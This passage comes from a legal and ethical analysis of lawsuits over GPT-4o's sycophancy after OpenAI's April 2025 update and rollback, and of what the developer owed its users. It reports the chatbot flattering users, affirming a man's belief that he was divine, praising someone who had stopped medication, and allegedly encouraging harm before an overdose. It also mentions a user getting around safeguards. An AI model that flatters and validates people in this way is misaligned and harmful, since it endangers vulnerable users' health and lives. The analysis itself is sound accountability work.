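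A plaintiff who blamed the update itself would need chats from those days, records of which version produced them, and evidence that the answers led to the injury. Lines has some of this evidence. His lawyers say he used ChatGPT almost daily in April and May and that its talk of his divinity hindered his recovery, so he might argue that the update prolonged his illness. But the message they quote about his divinity is from 23 April, the day before the release. The Reddit user who reported being praised for stopping medication is another possible example, but nobody has established whether that person was harmed.

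### Proof of knowledge rather than cause

The update better supports the claims of people injured after it, because OpenAI acknowledged in its explanation of 2 May 2025 that sycophancy raised mental health concerns. Carrier's lawyers can argue that by July OpenAI understood the danger, had gone back to a version with the same tendency, and hadn't told users. In terms of Hand's formula, OpenAI could no longer treat the probability of harm as speculative, and a warning would have been a small burden.

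OpenAI could answer that it had withdrawn the faulty version promptly and had good reason to think the restored one was safer. The strength of that answer would depend on its evidence about the restored version. If OpenAI's tests in May or June showed that GPT-4o was still markedly sycophantic, the plaintiffs would have a strong case that the company knew of the problem. If OpenAI hadn't tested it, the plaintiffs could argue that a reasonable company would have done so after the events of April.

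The Raines and Lines can't use the update this way, because what OpenAI learned in late April doesn't show what it knew earlier. They might present the update as another example of a rushed launch, but courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove one careless act by pointing to another. Evidence from March is more useful to them. OpenAI announced its research on emotional reliance on 21 March 2025, a week before Lines's overdose, and Altman had at least some of the strange emails that month.

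Lines's lawyers also cite two later figures as evidence of what OpenAI knew in March, though neither shows this. Under a heading about what OpenAI "knew", they cite its October 2025 estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. They put this at 800,000, though OpenAI's percentage works out at about 560,000. They also infer that GPT-4o probably gave bad answers in 73 per cent of critical conversations, because the August release of GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a test that OpenAI had made deliberately difficult.

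Knowledge also affects the size of an award. The Raines and Lines want punitive damages, which California allows when a defendant consciously disregards other people's safety. A plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary negligence. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also prove that an officer, director or managing agent was involved. A tester's complaint on Slack would therefore be much weaker evidence than a warning that Altman or the head of ChatGPT had read and understood.

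### The attack on the May 2024 launch

Plaintiffs whose injuries came before the update rely heavily on the original launch. Lines's lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May, the day before Google was due to present its Gemini model. They say this cut safety testing to one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

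If the allegations are true, they are good evidence of a careless process, but they don't show that more time would have prevented these injuries. Edelson describes the preparedness team, whose members complained of being squeezed for time, as responsible for catastrophic risks. Another month of testing for those risks might never have covered a case like a lonely teenager or a man who thought he was Jesus. To connect the rushed launch to a death, the plaintiffs need to identify a test that OpenAI skipped and show that it would probably have exposed the relevant fault. The best candidate is a test of long conversations.

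Lines's case is also harder because his own lawyers allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o more emotionally engaging with updates in November 2024 and January 2025. That allegation weakens the link between his injury and the model as it stood in May 2024. His lawyers can avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI owed users reasonable care at every update and for as long as it offered the model.

### OpenAI's defences

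OpenAI's main answer in the Raine case is that Adam misused ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, quotes a court filing in which the company attributes his death, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him towards help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards.

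The plaintiffs plead that it was foreseeable that people in distress would use ChatGPT. Lines's lawyers quote Altman as saying that many people use it "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". They add that long conversations are normal use. OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards often worked, but the Raines can cite them as evidence that the software repeatedly detected a suicidal user and then let the conversation continue.

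Misuse is a stronger defence when a user has disguised what he wants, for instance by claiming that a question is for a story. It is much weaker against Lines, who told ChatGPT plainly what he believed and asked for help. Even if a user is partly at fault, California courts usually reduce the damages in a negligence case rather than reject the claim.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The family's complaint includes a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Lines had suffered a brain injury in 2013 and had a manic episode on a flight on 10 February 2025, three weeks before the first chat in which he allegedly claimed to be Jesus. OpenAI can argue that both were already seriously ill and might have come to harm without ChatGPT.

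The plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT only has to have been a substantial factor in the harm. Under this California test, a cause must have contributed more than trivially, but it need not be the only one. Lines's lawyers call GPT-4o "the accelerant" and say he had never before had such an intense episode or any suicidal thoughts. That claim is more plausible than the claim that the chatbot created his illness. The messages ChatGPT allegedly sent just before the overdose are also stronger evidence than his general pattern of use, because they responded directly to what he was about to do.

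California's Civil Code bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't make that argument about GPT-4o. As quoted in the Lines complaint, though, the statute doesn't prevent OpenAI from blaming illness or a user's conduct.

Plaintiffs such as Brooks, who allege delusions but no physical injury, may face another obstacle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how a New York federal court dismissed claims about addictive online gambling, holding that the state's product liability law required physical injury. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but it shows how a judge might limit claims over purely psychological harm.

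Field (2026) reported on 21 October that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss three suits in the Florida State University cases. The company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. It has taken a similar position in California, where its filings in the coordinated cases call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

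The California plaintiffs answer that OpenAI designs, markets and sells ChatGPT to the public like any other mass-market product. They can cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over another company's chatbot, in which a federal judge let product claims proceed in May 2025. National Law Review reports that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, but Mondaq describes the question as still open. The parties settled before a ruling on the merits, so the case offers limited guidance.

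If OpenAI wins this argument, the strict liability counts could fail, but the negligence counts might survive. Service providers also owe a duty of care, and a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI ran its service carelessly. Some of the negligence counts are written as claims about a product's design, so the plaintiffs might have to amend them.

OpenAI therefore also disputes that it owed a duty to the shooting's victims. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, alleges that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognize the threat. If Doe's allegations are true, she has a stronger answer to a claim of ignorance, because OpenAI's system had flagged her stalker and she had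 reported him by name.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

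A state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that a particular version injured a particular person. The dates that are a problem for private plaintiffs therefore matter less, and OpenAI's assurance that the restored GPT-4o was "more balanced" could become relevant as a statement to consumers. Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November 2026, includes a negligence claim.

### Where the cases stand

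The number of private suits is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix counted four California complaints filed by Tech Justice Law and its partners on 14 October 2026, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. Many of the earlier complaints were already part of the coordinated proceeding, and the organization expected the new ones to join it. The count doesn't include suits over ChatGPT filed by other firms.

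The coordinated cases have moved slowly. Murphy's February 2026 order paused all 12 cases, including any challenge to whether the complaints stated a valid claim, until a trial judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge by August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to avoid delay.

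A federal judge has ruled against OpenAI once, on a procedural point. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let Soelberg's estate continue its federal suit alongside the state case brought for his mother's estate. Seeborg reasoned that whether GPT-4o's design caused the mother's death was a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and he did not decide either question.

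The Florida State University plaintiffs amended their suits after OpenAI moved to dismiss them in October. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too. At this stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. If OpenAI loses the motion, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that it was careless.

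## What a developer owes after finding such a tendency

Once a developer has discovered a harmful tendency in its model, it can no longer excuse the harm by saying that it didn't know. OpenAI wrote that by Sunday 27 April 2025 it was "clear" that the April update wasn't meeting its expectations. From then on, the company was knowingly leaving the model in place and needed a reason to do so. At first it had good reasons, because engineers need time to switch models without breaking the service, and a hasty replacement might have been worse. The need for a stable service can justify a delay of 24 hours, but not one of three months.

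OpenAI would have had duties even if the launch had been a reasonable error. If it had run a good sycophancy test that missed the flattery, it would still have been the only company able to remove the model, and it would still have had the records of who had used it. American law recognizes some duties of this kind, but limits them more tightly than most people's moral judgment would.

### Warnings and recalls in product law

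Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, makes a seller liable for harm caused by a failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable person in the seller's position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so when four conditions hold:

1. The product carries a substantial risk of injury or property damage, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
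2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, illustrates the conditions. In July 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a warning about riding on the back on the dashboard, where someone riding there wouldn't see it. In 2003 a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently passed nothing on within the company. The court predicted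 that New Hampshire's highest court would accept section 10 and allowed the plaintiffs to present the claim at trial.

After 2 May 2025, OpenAI could have met the practical conditions more easily than Textron could. It can identify most ChatGPT users by their accounts, and a message inside the app costs little to send. The dispute would be over whether there was a substantial risk. A plaintiff would have to show that the restored version of GPT-4o endangered people, but OpenAI's admission about mental health and risky behaviour was about the version it had removed.

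Textron had sold the golf car five years before the ride, but OpenAI supplies new answers every day, including to someone who opened ChatGPT in June. A plaintiff could therefore argue that OpenAI owes ordinary care with each answer, without relying on a special rule about warnings after a sale. That rule, Section 10, matters more for people who had already taken the model's advice and left to act on it.

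A duty to recall is harder to establish. Bexis (2024), on a blog that sides with drug and device manufacturers, quotes section 11 of the same Restatement. Under that section, a seller is liable over a recall only if the government specifically ordered it or the seller undertook it voluntarily, and the seller then failed to act reasonably. Bexis collects decisions from dozens of states rejecting any broader duty. The Restatement's reasons are that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products, and that government agencies can gather better data than a court about a recall's effects.

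California's courts have gone further. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), allows a jury to find a manufacturer negligent if it learned of a danger after the sale and failed to recall or retrofit the product when a reasonable manufacturer would have. The plaintiff must also show that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. Bexis cites *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the state's Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable for keeping a nonprescription medicine on the market. But the Food and Drug Administration had examined that medicine and decided that warnings were enough while research continued. No agency had made a similar decision about GPT-4o, so the case helps OpenAI less than it helps a drug company.

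OpenAI might face a claim even under the narrow rule. It chose to withdraw the April update, and a company that begins a voluntary recall must carry it out with reasonable care. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI handled the withdrawal carelessly by substituting another sycophantic version without telling users. OpenAI could reply that the substitute was safer than the version it replaced. That is a good answer for late April but a weaker one for July. A court would first have to decide whether changing a hosted model counts as a recall.

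The usual reasons for limiting recalls apply only partly to hosted software. In a decision Bexis quotes, a Georgia court pointed to the enormous cost of locating and replacing mass-marketed products. OpenAI has no products to locate and can replace a model for everyone in about a day. But the concern that recalls would punish improvement still applies. Almost every new model is safer than the last in some respect, so a developer that had to withdraw each old model immediately would have a reason to avoid measuring the difference in safety.

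### Harm that continues after a blameless act

Section 39 of the Restatement's part on physical and emotional harm sets out a broader duty. A person whose earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", creates a continuing risk of physical harm "of a type ..." must use reasonable care to prevent or minimize that harm.

Nora Freeman Engstrom explains the rule on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work. In one of her examples, Mel lends his car to a neighbour on Friday, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. Mel says nothing, and on Saturday the brakes fail and the neighbour is injured. Mel did nothing wrong in lending the car, but he can be liable for not warning the neighbour after his wife told him about the brakes.

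The California case *Tresemer v. Barke* concerned a doctor's alleged failure to warn a patient. Morton Barke fitted Donna Tresemer with a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield in August 1972, when doctors generally thought it safe. Serious doubts emerged about two years later. Writing for the appeals court, Stephens (1978) explained that Barke had shown he wasn't negligent in 1972. But Tresemer also alleged that he had later learned of the danger and never warned her, and the court refused to dismiss her case even though Barke had seen her only once.

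The analogy with ChatGPT is close where someone acts on bad advice after the conversation ends. Removing the April update kept that version from giving more bad advice, but a person who had already stopped taking a medicine because it encouraged them to was still at risk. Such physical harm is also characteristic of a chatbot that approves whatever people tell it. An unrelated injury, such as one from tripping over a cable while typing, would not support the same claim.

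Section 39 has limits that favour OpenAI. It covers only physical harm, so it would not help a user who lost money on a foolish business. It also establishes only that a duty exists, so a court would still have to decide whether the company's response was reasonable. According to Engstrom, 32 jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but judges seldom use it. In each of those jurisdictions except Texas and West Virginia, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. She suggests that lawyers may not know about it.

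### Regret and amends

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel something a bystander wouldn't, which he called agent-regret. Friends would rightly tell the driver that he wasn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too easily. The driver would also want to do something for the family, even if an insurer had already paid them.

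Williams's example can apply to a company even if the company feels nothing. The driver has a reason to act that doesn't depend on blame, and so does a developer whose product has hurt someone. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, an essay on the example, looks to tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond without blame to people who have caused harm by accident. On this approach, OpenAI could have offered its users help without first settling whether the launch was negligent.

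In *Making Amends* (2009), Linda Radzik argues that wrongdoers must try to become better, communicate respectfully with the people they wronged, and repair the harm. Margaret Urban Walker, in *Moral Repair* (2006), emphasizes restoring people's trust that others share their standards and will keep to them. If the April launch was negligent, OpenAI owed all of this. It published an unusually frank account of its mistake, which accomplished most of what Walker has in mind. It did much less of what Radzik requires, because it addressed the account to the general public, and the people who had received bad advice had no particular reason to read it.

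OpenAI can probably address its users individually, because ChatGPT already gives each person answers about their own life, often using stored information about them. This is a reply to the objection that these ideas suit neighbours better than a company with 500 million users, which can't have a personal relationship with each of them.

### Stopping the harm

OpenAI could withdraw the April update more easily than most manufacturers can recall a dangerous product. A carmaker recalling an airbag has to find the cars and persuade the owners to bring them in, and some never do. OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so it could reverse the update without users having to do anything. That same control had also let it spread the fault to everyone within two days, so it deserves no special credit for how easy the repair was.

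A rollback removes real improvements along with the fault. For the April update, the loss was small, because people had managed without its better scientific problem-solving a week earlier. Going back past March would have been harder to justify, since users would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding that they had relied on for a month. A developer could reduce this loss by keeping the stronger model for technical work and using an older one for personal conversations, but OpenAI didn't announce a router that could do anything similar until September.

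OpenAI met this duty well for the version it removed, which it withdrew within five days. It did worse with the version it restored, which stayed in place for 100 days with no announced retraining. OpenAI had a duty to repair that model as fast as it reasonably could, and it has published too little to show that it did.

A developer has to take seriously the people who wanted the old manner. Adults may reasonably prefer a warm chatbot to a cool one, and losing it can hurt them. Wu cites a 2024 study of the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion app, in which some users described the loss as a deletion and others as a death. A developer therefore owes attached users some warning before it withdraws a model. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o.

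Users' preference for a model is a good reason to keep it only if they know what they are choosing. A subscriber who selected GPT-4o in August 2025 after reading that it was much more sycophantic than GPT-5 made an informed choice, unlike one who selected it because it had called them a prophet. A developer can respect the first subscriber's choice and give the second some protection by keeping the model available with a plain warning and routing the riskiest conversations away from it.

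### Checking the other versions

A developer that finds a fault in one model should check its other models too, and if it doesn't yet understand the cause, it should search for the behaviour. If OpenAI looked only for versions trained with the thumbs signal described on 2 May, it would have cleared the March version, because by that account the signal was new in April. If it looked for flattery, it already had reason to suspect the March version, since Altman had complained publicly about the last couple of updates.

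The search should have covered more than ChatGPT. Wu notes that in March OpenAI had also offered that month's version to outside developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest", so people could have encountered the same flattery in another company's product without knowing that OpenAI had made the model. OpenAI could not easily warn those people, but it could have told the developers what to look for.

Even without a validated sycophancy test, OpenAI could have run a rough check in April. Its staff could have written 50 messages in which people described stopping medicine, hearing divine voices or risking their savings, and sent them to the last four versions of GPT-4o. Two people could have read the 200 answers in a day or so. If a version gave a dangerous answer to 5 per cent of such messages, the chance of seeing at least one among its 50 answers would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The check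 would have shown whether OpenAI could honestly tell users that the matter was resolved, though it wouldn't have measured the problem precisely.

OpenAI may have run a check like this privately, but it published no sycophancy score for any version of GPT-4o until the GPT-5 System Card in August, so users couldn't see a result for more than three months.

### Telling the people exposed

Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medications and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The user may have been testing the model. But if what they said was true, they would still have been off their medications when OpenAI finished the rollback, and the last thing ChatGPT had told them about it would still have been praise.

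The case for warning this person is strong by the standards of section 10. OpenAI knew by 2 May that the updated model had encouraged impulsive actions, and complaints about medication had already appeared in the press. It could identify the account and had good reason to think the person didn't know about the fault. A message could still have helped, because a relapse after stopping an antipsychotic often takes weeks or months to develop.

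The message should explain that for several days ChatGPT had agreed with people too readily, including about their health, and ask anyone who had stopped a medicine to speak to a doctor or pharmacist. It should not simply tell them to start again. For example, patients who have missed clozapine, an antipsychotic, for more than two days have to restart at a low dose under a doctor's supervision, because the full dose can be dangerous. The message also should not assume that the decision to stop was wrong, since some people have good reasons and a doctor's agreement.

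Many people ignore mass warnings, which is a serious argument against relying on one. Suppose that 500 of ChatGPT's 500 million users were acting on dangerous medical encouragement, and that 5 per cent of users would read a general notice. The notice would reach 25 of the 500. Now suppose that OpenAI used an automatic classifier to search conversations from those five days, and that it found 80 per cent of the people at risk and wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. OpenAI would send about 250,000 messages. If it placed each message inside the flagged conversation and half the recipients read it, the warning would reach 200 of the 500.

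These numbers are invented, but they show why a targeted notice could help far more people while bothering far fewer. The drawback is that nearly all of the 250,000 recipients would have no problem, and some would dislike learning that software had searched their chats about illness. OpenAI could limit the intrusion by using classifiers, as it had in its study with MIT, which covered millions of conversations without any person reading them. A message about their private thoughts might still terrify someone who believes that the walls are transmitting signals, which is a reason to keep it general and have psychiatrists help write it.

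Whether OpenAI owed its users a targeted search is debatable, but sending them no notice is much harder to defend. A short notice in the app, shown to everyone who had used ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April, would have taken very little effort and invaded nobody's privacy. Unless OpenAI sent one without saying so, the lack of a notice was its clearest failure after the rollback.

Warning users also doesn't release a developer from its other duties. California's instruction on recalls cites a 1998 case, *Springmeyer v. Ford*, for the principle that a customer's failure to respond to a recall notice doesn't automatically free the manufacturer from liability. If a developer knows that many people will ignore a warning, it has to make the model itself safer.

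### Helping people who were hurt

A developer that learns of a possible injury should at least reply to the person affected, preserve the conversation, and tell them which version of the model they were using. Only the developer can identify the version, and without it neither the person nor their doctor can tell whether the April update was involved. If the evidence shows that the model contributed to the injury, the developer should also help pay for treatment.

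Causation is hard to establish because some people who became ill while using ChatGPT would have become ill anyway. A company that offered money to everyone with a bad experience would also attract many weak claims and some false ones. These problems justify asking for evidence, but not waiting for a court judgment, because treatment is most useful early and lawsuits take years. A company can also help without admitting fault. Under Rule 409 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use an offer to pay medical expenses to prove that the company was liable for the injury.

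OpenAI has announced no offer of help to people harmed by the April update. It may have helped some of them privately, and no confirmed victim of those five days has come forward. It later worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, which protects future users but does nothing for someone hurt in April. Its conduct on this duty seems poor, but how poor is hard to say because nobody knows how many people needed help.

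### Correcting the process

After removing a fault, a developer has to change whatever allowed it to reach the public. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy and change how it treated its testers' doubts. It accepted both in its second explanation. It wrote that it needed to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing", which it had failed to do on 24 April.

Stricter approval can also do harm, because requiring many signatures for each model change delays improvements, including some that make the model safer. OpenAI's system prompt fix took one night partly because few people had to approve it. A sensible process would let staff return quickly to an earlier version in an emergency and require a fuller review within, say, two weeks. Under that rule, someone would have had to decide in mid-May whether the March version was good enough to keep.

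OpenAI had corrected the first of these faults by the time it released GPT-5. It is still unknown whether its testers now have more influence, and the "Code Orange" target for daily users suggests they will sometimes need it.

### Reporting and verifying the repair

Public reporting lets other developers check their own models for the same fault and helps users decide how far to trust the product. The report must explain what went wrong in enough detail to be useful, and it must cover the product people are using now. Although publishing carried legal risk and revealed something about its training methods to competitors, OpenAI gave a fuller account within a week than many companies give after a year. It fulfilled this duty better than any of the others, though the main flaw in its reporting was that it said nothing about the restored version.

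OpenAI also wrote that "real-world use helps us spot" subtle problems that its evaluations miss. That is true, but a developer that expects to find faults after release has to search for them among users who won't complain, and it should report what it finds even when nobody on social media has noticed.

To verify a repair, a developer should run the same test on the faulty version and its replacement, publish both results, and let an outside party repeat the test. If the test is public, engineers may train the next model to pass it. Keeping some of the prompts secret and giving them to an independent tester would largely solve this problem.

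OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-5 but not for the rollback. Researchers can no longer make one themselves, because OpenAI offers neither the April version nor the one that replaced it. Keeping a retired model available to a few approved laboratories would have cost little compared with running it for the public.

### What the states have demanded and what they require

The attorneys general of 42 US states and territories, counting the District of Columbia, asked for most of these things in a letter of 9 December 2025 to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Attorneys General, 2025). They based their account of sycophancy partly on OpenAI's explanation of 2 May. California's attorney general did not sign, according to the list of signatories in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter's 16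 demands go beyond remedies, and some concern only children. The table shows those that correspond to the duties discussed here.

| Duty | What the attorneys general asked companies to do |
|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Recall a product if they can't stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs |
| Tell exposed users | Notify them "promptly, clearly, and directly", and keep a warning permanently on the screen |
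| Correct the process | Test before release, separate revenue goals from safety decisions, name responsible executives, and protect staff who raise concerns |
| Report publicly | Log incidents and corrective measures, and publish response times, for example 24 hours for high-risk outputs |
| Verify the repair | Publish changes to training and evaluation, and submit models to independent audits |

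Of the demands in the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI's response in April most clearly failed to meet the one for direct notice, although the letter came seven months later. The attorneys general did not demand compensation or treatment for people who have been hurt.

Some of the demands are badly drafted. The attorneys general define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, and they include humanlike answers. ChatGPT gives false answers every day, so a company that followed the definition literally would have to notify its users constantly, and they would soon stop reading the notices. They would probably ignore a permanent on-screen warning too. The letter also asks companies to train everyone who provides human feedback in their policies on sycophancy. That could help with hired raters, but the feedback signal in the April update came from ordinary users clicking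 thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no company can train all of them.

In their letter, the attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and warned that failing to adopt adequate safeguards might violate existing state laws on defective products, warnings and deceptive practices. They also wrote that the duty to monitor and remedy harmful outputs continues after release. A court might agree, but the letter is not a law, so the court would decide under the existing state laws, whose limits on recalls and warnings still apply.

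Legislatures have set more specific but much narrower requirements. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* notes that Utah and New York had already enacted chatbot rules when the letter appeared. Utah's 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and restricts how companies advertise through them and use people's health information. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

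California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. Whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT may be disputed, because it defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

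A second California law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines those incidents mainly by catastrophic risk, stolen models and loss of control. A model whose flattery leads people to stop taking their medicine would usually fall outside that definition, even if thousands of people stopped. None of these four laws requires a developer that discovers such a fault to tell the people who received the advice.
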